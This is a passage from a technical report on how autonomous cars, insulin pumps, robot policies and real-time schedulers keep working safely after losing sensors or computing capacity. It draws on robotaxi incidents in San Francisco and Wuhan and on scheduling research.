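| C | Lidar and left-side radars | Car at 25 m/s in the middle of three lanes, vehicle 50 m ahead at 20 m/s, another 50 m behind in the right lane at 27 m/s | Changes lanes at 7.5 s and 12.1 s and stops on the shoulder |

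Scenario C shows the benefit of tracking information. The car loses a lidar and several radars, but the loss affects only the left side, so the car can still reach the shoulder. A simpler system might respond to the same loss by stopping in lane.

Scenario A is less reassuring than it looks. The simulator counted the car as stopped once its speed fell to 2 m/s. Braking from there to a standstill takes another 0.3 m at 6 m/s² and 1 m at 2 m/s², so if the researchers measured the 1.3 m at that point, very little of it was left. The researchers acknowledge that the risk of a rear-end collision would be higher if the vehicle behind were closer or faster, or its driver slower to react.

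Only Scenario B has a comparison. A car that simply braked at 4 m/s² was hit from behind after 2.75 s. With the scenario's starting values, that collision should happen at about 3.4 s even if the following driver never braked, so the simulated car may have braked harder than the description suggests. Holding speed is still plausibly better, but this depends on the assumption that the following driver notices the external display and starts braking within 2 s.

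In all three scenarios, the researchers told the software in advance which sensors had failed. The results therefore support the choice of manoeuvre when the list of failures is correct, but a real monitor may supply a late or incomplete list.

### When no permitted action remains

The cautious assumptions behind virtual objects can rule out every action. Suppose a car at 25 m/s follows another at 50 m, which just meets the 2 s headway limit, and then loses its forward sensors. The software now assumes a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 52 m, before counting latency, so the car can't stop in time. The Keio car would brake at its 6 m/s² limit and run past the virtual obstacle. This would usually be harmless, since the real vehicle was probably still moving, but the software could no longer guarantee a stop without a collision.

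A controller in this position still has to send some command. If it sends nothing, the brakes and motors may simply keep following the last one. Designers therefore need a ranked list of last resorts. One approach is to let the controller break a condition at a price. It chooses the command u and the size of the breach δ that minimise

(u − u₁)² + kδ²

where u₁ is the main controller's command and k is a large number. The controller then breaks the condition only when it must, and by as little as possible. If several conditions conflict, each can have its own k.

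Setting those weights means deciding which danger to accept. When hard braking becomes necessary, the Keio rule weighs an assumed vehicle more heavily than a real one, though the reverse seems reasonable. The researchers prioritize the obstacle ahead because of traffic liability, and they say the conflict in Scenario A needs more study. Stopping can itself cause a collision, so liability alone is a weak basis for the ranking.

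Developers can find many of these dead ends before the car goes on the road. A computer can check all 8,192 sensor combinations at a range of speeds and following distances and list the cases with no permitted action. For each case, they can then increase the following distance, add a sensor or specify a last-resort action.

### Restricting a learned controller

If the main controller is a neural network, separate software has to enforce the list of permitted actions. Suppose the example car, at 15 m/s with a latency of 0.9 s, remembers a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. It will travel 13.5 m before the brakes act, so it has to brake at 225/(2 × 36.5) = 3.1 m/s² or more to stop in time. If the network selects braking at only 1 m/s², the software has to override it.

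**Action masking** removes forbidden actions before the network chooses. It suits networks that pick from a fixed list, such as braking at 0, 2, 4 or 6 m/s². If the network gives these options probabilities of 50%, 40%, 8% and 2%, the mask sets the first two to zero and scales up the rest:

p′(a) = p(a) / (sum of p over the permitted actions)

The options of 4 and 6 m/s² then have probabilities of 80% and 20%. The network can't choose a forbidden action, but it may choose badly among the permitted ones because it rarely used them in training. One time in five, it would brake harder than necessary.

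**Shielding** works like the Simplex switch, replacing the network's choice with a verified pattern if the choice is unsafe. Here the shield would discard the request for 1 m/s² and might brake at 4 m/s² instead. The replacement uses nothing the network has learned, and it can put the car in situations the network never encountered in training, which may lead to further bad requests.

**Filtering**, the method that barrier functions use, changes the request as little as possible, here from 1 to 3.1 m/s². It interferes least with normal driving but keeps the car at the edge of what is permitted. Braking at exactly 3.1 m/s² would stop the car at the obstacle with no distance to spare, so the limit has to include the position error and a safety margin. The nearest permitted command can also jump from one cycle to the next, for example when the car can pass an obstacle on either side.

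All three methods depend on the list being correct. If the monitor can't tell whether the forward cameras work, the safest list contains only the actions that are permitted in both cases. A proactive planner does the same while it can't tell which future it is in. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system might treat such a question as settled once one answer's probability exceeds, for example, 95%. If the estimate that the cameras work is only just above that threshold, the vehicle could attempt an in-lane stop without detecting lane markings as often as one time in 20.

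### Insulin pumps that lose their glucose sensor

Many people depend on automated insulin pumps, which already restrict their actions after sensor loss. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and the pump's software adjusts a background flow, called basal insulin, about every five minutes. Some models also give larger correction doses. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous drop in glucose, but several hours without any can lead to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, so switching the pump off is not a safe fallback for long.

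A comparison by ADCES (2026), the US Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists, describes what five systems do when glucose data stop.

| System | What it still delivers | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | A basal rate set by the algorithm, with no automatic corrections | Manual mode if the user doesn't enter a fingerstick reading before a timer expires |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | The basal rates programmed for the user | Manual mode after 20 min without data; automation returns with the data |
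| Omnipod 5 | A basal rate set by the algorithm | Starts after 20 min without data; never switches to manual mode |
| twiist | The basal rates programmed for the user | Starts within 30 min once data have been missing for over 15 min; automation returns with the data |
| iLet | Automated doses based on the user's fingerstick readings and stored history | 72 h, then no insulin until the sensor reconnects |

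The first four systems keep an action that doesn't need a current glucose reading and drop the ones that do. The iLet keeps more of its abilities by getting the reading from a person. But its final step is the harshest, because it has no manual mode to fall back on. Users never program basal rates into it, and the only setting it needs at the start is body weight. ADCES advises users to have a backup plan for delivering insulin in case the sensor is out for longer than 72 hours.

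The time limits vary widely. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* gives the 780G's limit as four hours of dosing from history, while Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a help page for Auto Mode, gives 90 minutes. The Omnipod 5 has no limit. The differences may reflect what the pump switches to next as much as any danger in the limited mode. Switching from one fixed basal rate to another gains little, so there is less reason to force it.

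The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the iLet's software in May 2023. According to the agency's summary (FDA, 2023), the software may give an automatic correction of at most 3 units of insulin in response to the sensor, but up to 6 units in response to a single fingerstick reading when the sensor is offline. The other pumps do the reverse and lower the limit when they have poorer information. The iLet's limit is probably higher because fingerstick readings arrive hours apart, so each dose has to replace many small ones. The larger dose also means that a wrong reading could do more harm.

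The main trial tested the iLet with its sensor working, in 440 people at 16 clinics over 13 weeks. NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* reports that HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over several months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and didn't change in the control group. The iLet group also spent about 2.5 more hours a day in the target range.

The trial included an optional follow-up of 48 to 60 hours to test sensor loss. Participants wore a sensor whose readings they couldn't see, and the iLet worked from their fingersticks. Innolitics (2023), a firm that summarises FDA filings, reports that 54 people used this mode for about 49.5 hours, with no severe low glucose and no ketoacidosis. That is encouraging, but with only 54 people, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 5% per episode. The test was also shorter than the 72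 hours the device allows, and participants had already used the iLet for 13 weeks, long enough for it to learn their needs. It may perform worse for someone whose sensor fails in the first week.

### Training one policy to tolerate missing sensors

Instead of removing actions, a developer can train one policy, a learned rule that turns sensor data into actions, to keep working when inputs disappear. The usual method is modality dropout, which blanks out one type of input in some training examples so that the policy must learn to use the others.

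Shikada, Osamura and colleagues tested a version of this on a real two-armed robot (*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, 2026). The robot used three cameras, the electric currents in its motors (which reveal contact forces) and a written instruction. Networks trained on such data tend to rely mostly on the cameras. The researchers estimated this reliance from the network's attention weights, which determine how strongly each input influences the output. At each training step, they blanked out the input with the largest share of attention in up to 60% of the examples. They also rewarded the network slightly for spreading its attention evenly.

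Each policy attempted each of six tasks five times, including closing a zipper, folding a towel and pulling out a plug. In the vision-loss test, the software blanked all three cameras for a randomly chosen 10% of action chunks, the short sequences of movements that the policy plans at once.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
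| Dropout of the dominant input | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Dropout of a random input | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Ordinary training clearly left the robot vulnerable. The new method's total did not change, but the robot did worse at folding towels and disposing of rubbish and better at unplugging. With all cameras working, the robot using the new method failed all five attempts to close the zipper, whereas the ordinary policy succeeded in three. A score of 15 in 30 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 31% to 69%.

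Shikada and colleagues tested brief losses of vision. *CoTacWAM* (2026) removed the robot's wrist camera for the whole task but kept its head camera, sense of touch and joint positions. A policy trained with dropout succeeded in 70% of attempts at wiping a surface and 75% at handling tofu, compared with 80% and 85% with all inputs. Three other policies that used touch failed every attempt without the wrist camera.

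Other policies lose much less. In a tool-hanging task in *StereoPolicy* (2026), success without the wrist camera fell from 96% to 94% for a policy that used a pair of external cameras, from 90% to 86% for one that used ordinary images, and from 76% to 62% for one that used 3D points. The 2-point drop is smaller than the variation between training runs, about 3 points. These figures are useful for deciding whether a robot needs a wrist camera, but they are weaker evidence about losing one mid-task if the policies were trained without it.

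*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that even methods designed for robustness recover little after complete camera failure, and that many methods for missing data need retraining for each new pattern of missing inputs. Such retraining would not work for the Keio car, which has thousands of patterns and no time to retrain during an incident.

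### What each approach can guarantee

A restricted controller can guarantee that it won't take a forbidden action, and that the pattern is safe if its conditions hold. Both guarantees depend on the monitor detecting the loss and on the designers having linked each kind of information to the right actions. The controller can't guarantee that it will finish the job, or even that it will have a permitted action.

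A policy trained with dropout keeps its full range of actions, and it may finish tasks that a restricted controller would abandon. The evidence for it is a success rate, which holds only for conditions like those tested. To show with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. The robot experiments fall far short of that. This matters little for folding towels, because the robot can try again, but it matters for driving, where a collision can't be undone.

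Dropout training doesn't remove the need for detection either. Shikada and colleagues blanked the camera data completely, so the policy had a clear sign that the data were missing. A policy trained only on blanked inputs may keep relying on a frozen or misaligned camera.

Developers can combine the approaches by letting a dropout-trained policy propose actions and a filter limit them. In the robot tests, the commanded movement changed abruptly when a chunk planned without vision arrived. The jump averaged 3.1 times the normal size with ordinary training and 2.3 times with targeted dropout. A filter could cap such jumps, but too tight a cap would also slow an emergency manoeuvre.

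## When stopping is itself dangerous

The straight stop is the only one of the three stop types that stays available after every sensor loss, so a badly impaired car will often use it. Engineers verify such a stop for one car on one stretch of road, without checking whether an ambulance needs the lane or whether a hundred other cars are stopping at the same time. These situations have since arisen on public roads in San Francisco and Wuhan.

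### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had been driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The cars' sensors had not failed. Waymo says the cars recognised the dark lights in the vast majority of cases, and nothing in the city's records contradicts this. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee before going and waits until someone answers. The employee advises the car on the safest action but doesn't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously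 navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left some cars waiting.

The backlog took hours to develop. Lights began to fail by noon, but Waymo reports no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above normal. The company had been sending cars back to its depot since about 3 p.m. because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5:55 p.m. it suspended rides and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

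Press reports such as *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) put the disruption at nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and more than 60 cars moved by hand. The first figure comes from Waymo's answer to the regulator, in which the company reported 1,593 stops and wrote that over 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. The city's transport agency subtracted that share and assumed that as many as 64 cars needed manual retrieval (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, SFMTA, 2026). Since Waymo said "over" 96%, the remainder can't exceed 63, which fits the "at least 63" that the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing. In the same report, SFCTA confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

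| Figure | What it counts | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed | Doesn't show how many crossings involved a long wait |
| 829 | Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 p.m. | Not all of them got stuck |
| 1,593 | Stops of 120 s or more in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help | One car can account for several, and some were due to ordinary congestion |
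| About 63 | Stops that ended with a person retrieving the car | Includes cars already parked out of traffic |
| 42 | Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | Probably an undercount; the previous Saturday had six |

The effects on emergency services are clearer than the totals. A Waymo car blocked the first fire crew at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other units. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire in Chinatown. SFMTA concedes that it can't always separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout in its records, and most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to robotaxis.

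### How remote help runs out

Remote staff can look sufficient for years and then fall far behind within an hour. Suppose N cars share staff who can answer c requests a minute, and each car drives for T minutes on average before it needs help. If the average wait is W, each car sends one request every T + W minutes. Once a queue has settled, the staff are working at full speed, so

N/(T + W) = c

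W = N/c − T

A negative result means no lasting queue forms. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars whose staff can answer 20 requests a minute, N/c is 40 minutes. On a normal day each car asks for help every 100 minutes, so the staff keep up easily. In a blackout each car might ask after every 20 minutes of driving. The wait then settles at 20 minutes, and half the fleet is stopped at any moment.

Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would remove that queue. The formula leaves out the congestion that stopped cars create, which produces more unusual scenes and more requests. It also can't be applied to the real fleet, because at the hearing on 2 March 2026 Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

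The problem resembles common-mode failure in sensors. A company can plan for a small staff if cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need the same help at once.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also short of capacity. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold. The mayor eventually texted the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). A smaller failure of the same kind had happened on 8 June 2025, when five calls to the hotline produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text.

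The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests other ways remote help could fail. A blackout could take down the wireless network, or a car could reject every action that staff propose. He also saw images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then achieve nothing, because the car at the front of the jam could be near the back of the queue. Smith calls his explanations speculation, and Waymo's later account points to overload rather than a lost connection.

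He also returns to what counts as a minimal risk condition. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably a Level 3 system because it depends on a person to finish the manoeuvre. The blackout supports his view, since the cars were physically able to leave the junctions and most did so once someone answered.

### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and couldn't move. Police attributed this to a "system failure" but were still investigating the cause, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). They received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said nobody was injured, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which describes the system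 failure as suspected.

The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, not from the police statement. The officer said the doors could be opened but that some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some passengers were in the cars for nearly two hours.

"System failure" could mean a failed central server, a faulty software update, a lost data link or a fault in the cars themselves, and each has a different remedy. If the cars stopped because they lost a central service, they need to be able to reach the roadside without it. If an update disabled the driving software, each car needs a separate fallback that the update can't affect. The police account doesn't explain why the cars stopped in traffic lanes.

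A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving across the country, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. A freeze like this limits the size of the next outage, which is reasonable when the cause isn't publicly known, but it doesn't fix the cars already on the road.

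### When a whole fleet stops at once

A stop that is acceptable for one car can become unacceptable when its neighbours do the same. Suppose fog cuts the sight of several cars like the illustrative one on the same block of a street with two lanes in each direction. Each car stops in whichever lane it occupies, and each stop meets its own verified conditions. One stopped car leaves a lane open. If the cars are equally likely to be in either lane, the chance that n of them heading the same way block both lanes is

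1 − 2^(1−n)

This is 50% for two cars and 94% for five. Something similar happened in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped in travel lanes at the same time and blocked the narrow streets. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) includes this incident.

Choosing a better place to stop doesn't fully solve this. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, judge that stopping on the hard shoulder is usually least risky, but warn that the shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from one fleet. Their analysis otherwise deals only with privately owned cars.

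Restarting a fleet creates another queue. Kröger and Brettin point out that ISO's standard for minimal risk manoeuvres requires human interaction before a car resumes driving, whereas the EU regulation can also allow it to resume after its own self-checks. If 100 cars stop together and ten people each take five minutes per car, the last cars will restart after 50 minutes. Self-checks would be much faster, but a shared software fault that caused the stop could also affect the checks.

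### The Cruise crash

In the blackout, cars stood still when they should have moved. The opposite error occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, after a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi stopped, then began a standard pull-over to get out of traffic without detecting the person underneath, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m).

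Cruise did not at first fully disclose the dragging. California's regulators revoked its permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions because it clears the lane and protects the passengers from traffic behind them. But the car also has to check for obstacles under its own body. Cameras, radars and lidar mostly point outward, and in ordinary driving a designer can assume that the space underneath is clear because the car has just driven over it. After a collision with a person, that assumption is no longer safe because the person may be under the car.

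The unchecked condition was therefore that nobody was under the car. Under the cautious rule that an unconfirmed condition counts as unmet, the car should have ruled out pulling over as soon as it hit someone, and stayed where it was until a person had looked underneath. Staying would have blocked a lane, but that harm is small compared with the harm of moving, so a controller can't use a fixed ranking in which the roadside is always better than the lane.

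### The argument over stopping

*When Stopping Fails* makes the fullest case against relying on a stop. Tandon and colleagues argue that current designs treat safety mainly as avoiding collisions, so when the system is uncertain, the car slows down, stops and turns on its hazard lights. This protects the car and the people immediately around it, but it can also delay an ambulance and leave police and firefighters to clear the road. In Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near a mass shooting in 2026 and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until a responder moved the car.

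The proposed solution is for cars to cooperate with people on the scene. A car should recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions, and account for its confidence in those instructions when it plans. One cited gesture recogniser was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 s, but only in controlled conditions and with a limited set of gestures. Smoke or darkness could reduce that accuracy in the emergencies where crews most need it.

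The paper's evidence supports a narrower claim than its title. The 11 entries come from news reports, hearings and official documents, and Tandon and colleagues concede that they are a small sample of inconsistently reported events. The collection doesn't show how many stops prevented a crash. Some entries describe cars that failed to stop when they should have, driving into downed wires or away from police. Tandon and colleagues say that the Cruise car's sudden stop caused more harm, but the dragging happened because the car moved again afterwards, so that crash is better evidence for staying stopped.

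One argument for stopping is that it removes the car's kinetic energy, which is 225 kJ (½mv²) for a 2,000 kg car at 15 m/s. A stationary car can't run into anyone, and it doesn't need a correct state estimate to stay where it is, so further sensor failures don't make its situation worse. Stopping also gives a person time to examine the problem, whereas a wrong steering decision at speed may be impossible to undo.

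Stopping minimises the damaged car's kinetic energy, but not necessarily the energy of the likeliest crash, because other vehicles are still moving. In a rear-end collision between two cars of equal mass m, the energy available to crush metal and injure people is at most ¼m(Δv)², where Δv is the difference between their speeds. If a 2,000 kg car at 15 m/s hits a stationary car of the same mass, that is 112.5 kJ. If the car in front is moving at 10 m/s, it is 12.5 kJ, one ninth as much. At a motorway speed of 30 m/s, hitting a stationary car involves up to 450 kJ.

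Kröger and Brettin reach a similar conclusion without the calculation. They regard stopping in a motorway lane as usually unsafe, and stopping on an urban road as less critical because other traffic is slower. They also list the dangers of moving a stopped car. Its fault could make it swerve into a worse position, a remote operator could lose the connection halfway, and drivers who expect it to stay still could be surprised. In some cases, leaving the car where it is and moving it are both unacceptable, and the operator has to choose one.

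Kröger and Brettin's more radical suggestion is to let a car drive only where a stop would end in an acceptable state. A car that couldn't stop acceptably in a long tunnel, for instance, wouldn't enter it, even if it could normally drive through without trouble. This makes sense because it moves the decision to a time when all the sensors still work. It could rule out many useful roads, though, and they don't define the acceptable level of risk. They also give no measured crash rates. They rely on a list of nearly 30 causes and on decision trees for five of them, which they drew up in two brainstorming sessions.

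If the example car is on a slow city street and its position in the lane is too uncertain for it to continue, stopping in the lane is probably the best option. On a fast road, there is a strong case for continuing slowly to a better place to stop, if the car can see far enough to do so.

### Remedies since the blackout

Waymo's first fixes reduced the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without asking remote staff. An automatic alert warns Waymo when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should let it act before a long queue forms. Waymo told the March hearing that it had also given hotline staff more training and created a triage system for urgent problems.

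These measures address the cause that Waymo identified, but they apply only to dark traffic lights. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Before the next storms, the company suspended its whole San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 a.m. on 23 November (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Pausing in advance lets the cars wait in depots instead of at junctions, but it works only when the hazard is predicted, as a storm can be, and not for an earthquake that comes without warning.

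Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco's agencies asked the state to make companies write emergency plans, consult local authorities about them, and rehearse them in joint exercises. They want the requirements to grow with fleet size. A shared fault that causes a harmless backlog in a fleet of 20 cars can close a district when the fleet has 800.

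A car that asks for help too readily blocks junctions, but making cars less hesitant has its own risk. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident, three robotaxis entered a closed section of US Route 101. Waymo says that its recent encounters on that road involved no injuries or collisions. Nothing indicates that the blackout update caused these incidents, but they show that a car that asks for help too rarely may drive towards road workers.

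Suspending the service also does more harm as people rely on it more. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles. A city where few residents own cars could not easily evacuate without its robotaxis.

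## Keeping essential computations running on less capacity

A damaged car that has to drive on to a better stopping place depends on its own computers, and if they have slowed down, an accurate result can arrive too late to be safe. Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s, and the perception software, which finds and identifies objects in the sensor data, places her exactly where she was 0.9 s ago. She has since moved 1.35 m, enough to step from the kerb into the car's lane. Engineers therefore give each calculation a deadline and treat a late result as a fault.

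### A schedule that no longer fits

Suppose the example car has a 100 ms control cycle and must finish five tasks in each cycle. At half capacity, every task takes twice as long.

| Task | Full capacity | Half capacity, all tasks | Half capacity, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (braking and steering commands) | 4 ms | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Monitor | 8 ms | 16 ms | 16 ms |
| Collision checking | 12 ms | 24 ms | 24 ms |
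| Perception | 50 ms | 100 ms | 36 ms (a smaller model) |
| Prediction of other road users' movements | 15 ms | 30 ms | Dropped |
| Total | 89 ms | 178 ms | 84 ms |

If the software processes every set of sensor data in order, the delay grows by 78 ms with each result, and the tenth result arrives 0.88 s after its measurement. Skipping to the newest data keeps the delay between 178 and 278 ms, but the car then gets only 5.6 new results a second for braking and steering.

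The car needs both changes, because dropping prediction alone would leave 148 ms of work and using the smaller perception model alone would leave 114 ms. The smaller model takes 18 ms at full capacity, so the reduced schedule still works with 42% of the processor.

| Tasks that run | Capacity needed |
|---|---|
| All five, with full perception | 89% |
| All except prediction | 74% |
| All five, with the smaller perception model | 57% |
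| Control, monitor, collision checking, smaller model | 42% |
| Control, monitor, collision checking | 24% |

In the last row, the car gets no new picture of the road, so it can only complete a stop along a path it has already checked.

Without prediction, the car can still measure the positions and speeds of other road users, but it can't estimate where they are likely to go. The collision check therefore has to allow for every physically possible movement. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s may be anywhere within 4 m after two seconds, so a person waiting 3 m from the car's path can force it to slow down.

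The smaller model creates a more dangerous gap because nothing alerts the car to the objects it misses. The model is likely to miss small and distant objects first, and it may also confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian or overlook a hand signal. The car can therefore perceive less even when every sensor works perfectly. Before setting a speed limit for driving with this model, developers need to measure how far away it can detect each kind of object, on the car's own hardware and at the temperatures that cause throttling.

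### Ranking tasks in advance

Software can drop the right tasks in an emergency only if engineers have ranked them beforehand. Mixed-criticality scheduling is the study of how tasks of different criticality, meaning the level of assurance against failure that each task needs, can share a processor. The field began with Vestal's *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007). In the aviation standard Vestal used, an error in a level A task might cause the loss of the aircraft, while an error in a level D task might at worst be inconvenient.

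Engineers usually don't know the longest time a program can take, so they use an estimate, and the more certain they need to be, the higher they set it. In three avionics systems that Vestal examined, the time budgets were on average 21%, 34% and 72% above the longest times seen in tests.

Even the smallest of those allowances would make the car's reduced schedule too long. If its 84 ms total comes from the longest times measured in tests, adding 21.4% gives 102 ms. Vestal's method checks each task with time estimates only as cautious as that task requires. The three essential tasks take 48 ms, or 58 ms with the allowance, so they fit easily. Perception has to fit only by the measured times, and it does, because the total is then 84 ms. Perception may therefore occasionally finish late, and the car has to tolerate that.

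For a processor that always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, Vestal calculates the longest time R that task i can take to finish:

Rᵢ = Σ ⌈Rᵢ/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(Lᵢ)

The sum covers task i and every task j with higher priority. Tⱼ is the time between runs of task j, the brackets round up to a whole number of runs, and Cⱼ(Lᵢ) is task j's time budget at the assurance level of task i. R appears on both sides of the equation, so the engineer starts with the task's own budget and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing.

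Vestal's example shows how this affects priorities. Task 1 has level B and runs every 2 ms. Its budget is 1 ms under the level B estimate and 2 ms under the stricter level A estimate. Task 2 has level A, runs every 4 ms and needs 1 ms. The usual rule gives priority to the task with the shorter deadline, task 1. The level A check on task 2 must then assume that task 1 uses all of the processor's time, so task 2 fails the check. With the priorities reversed, task 2 finishes in 1 ms and task 1, checked at level B, finishes in 1 + 1 = 2 ms, which meets its deadline.

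Always running the most critical task first can miss deadlines that a different order would meet. *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review by Burns and Davis (2022), gives an example in which a critical job needs 100 ms and is due in 101 ms, while a less critical one needs 1 ms and is due in 2 ms. If the critical job runs first, the other finishes 99 ms late. In the opposite order, both finish on time.

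For one of Vestal's three workloads, the traditional method could guarantee every deadline even if every task took up to 1.24 times as long as planned. The new methods raised this limit to 1.76 times, which is 42% more. The improvements for the other two workloads were 11% and 59%. Vestal calls the results suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody had collected the data with his methods in mind and he had to construct the estimates for each level himself.

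A less critical task that is allowed to interrupt a critical one could run for too long, so the operating system has to stop any task that exceeds its time budget. *MCS safety* (Heiser, 2026) describes this isolation as a core duty of the operating system.

### When the whole processor slows down

Vestal's method covers a single task that takes longer than expected, but throttling slows every task. Baruah and Guo (2013) address this case in *Mixed Criticality Scheduling upon Varying Speed Processors*. They point out that safety-critical systems increasingly use ordinary commercial processors, which are designed for good average speed rather than predictable timing. In their scheme, as Burns and Davis describe it, the processor follows a prepared timetable at normal speed and runs only the critical jobs at degraded speed, nearest deadline first.

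Designers also have to plan the switch between modes, because a system that meets its deadlines in both modes can still miss them during the switch. If the car runs perception at the start of the cycle, a sudden drop to half capacity makes the full model use the entire 100 ms, and the brakes get no new command. If control runs first, it takes 8 ms instead of the expected 4 ms, so the software can detect the slowdown and choose the smaller model before perception starts. The first slow cycle then still finishes in 84 ms. Burns and Davis report that scheduling improves considerably if a job can indicate on arrival whether it will overrun.

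The capacity table assumes that half the speed means twice the time, but tasks on a multicore processor can also slow down because the cores share memory and delay one another. Burns and Davis cite work on an eight-core system in which a task that spent only 10% of its time fetching data from memory could take up to 300% longer because of these delays. At that rate, the car's 12 ms collision check would take 48 ms, even with its own core running at full speed. One remedy in their review is to time the critical task as it runs and stop less critical work on other cores when the task can't tolerate any more delay.

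### Reduced service instead of none

Some tasks with a low criticality rating still matter for safety. Burns and Davis warn that low-criticality functions "cannot simply be dropped". Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, a function may have a low rating because its failure is very unlikely, even if the consequences would be severe. The standard also lets engineers build a highly critical function from several less critical parts that work differently. A scheduler that dropped one of these parts to save time would remove the protection that justified the design. Designers can prevent this by giving each task a separate importance rating that determines which tasks the scheduler drops first.

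Many schemes now keep less critical tasks running with reduced service. *EDF-VD Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Systems with Degraded Quality Guarantees* (Liu, Spasic and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that gives these tasks smaller time budgets. The method runs the task with the nearest deadline first, but sets artificially early deadlines for critical tasks so that they have time in reserve if they overrun. It may need a processor up to a third faster than an ideal scheduler would need for the same guarantee.

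Another option is to run tasks less often. *Combining Task-level and System-level Scheduling Modes for Mixed Criticality Systems* (2020) describes lengthening the interval between runs of less critical tasks and shortening it again when the critical workload permits. In the example car, prediction takes 30 ms at half capacity. Spreading it over three cycles adds 10 ms to each, for a total of 94 ms. The car then gets a new prediction every 0.3 s instead of none, but its spare time per cycle falls from 16 ms to 6 ms.

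The car could also keep the full perception model and spread it over two cycles, which takes 98 ms per cycle without prediction. Each result would be up to 0.4 s old before a new one replaced it, compared with about 0.2 s for the smaller model. The full model is probably better on an open road, where distant objects matter most, and the smaller one in a crowded street. However, the full model's schedule has only 2 ms to spare, so it would often miss deadlines.

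If an entire processor fails, shutting down non-critical applications can make room for critical ones. In simulations with a balanced mix of the two, Weiss and colleagues found that this reduced the overhead of redundancy by 80% compared with running permanent duplicates, but made the non-critical applications less reliable. The researchers' software works out the new arrangement during operation. Calculating it in advance would require a plan for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of working and failed computers, where n is the number of computers. Manufacturers now prefer a few powerful computers, so n is small, and the more serious objection is that every newly installed application would make all the plans out of date.

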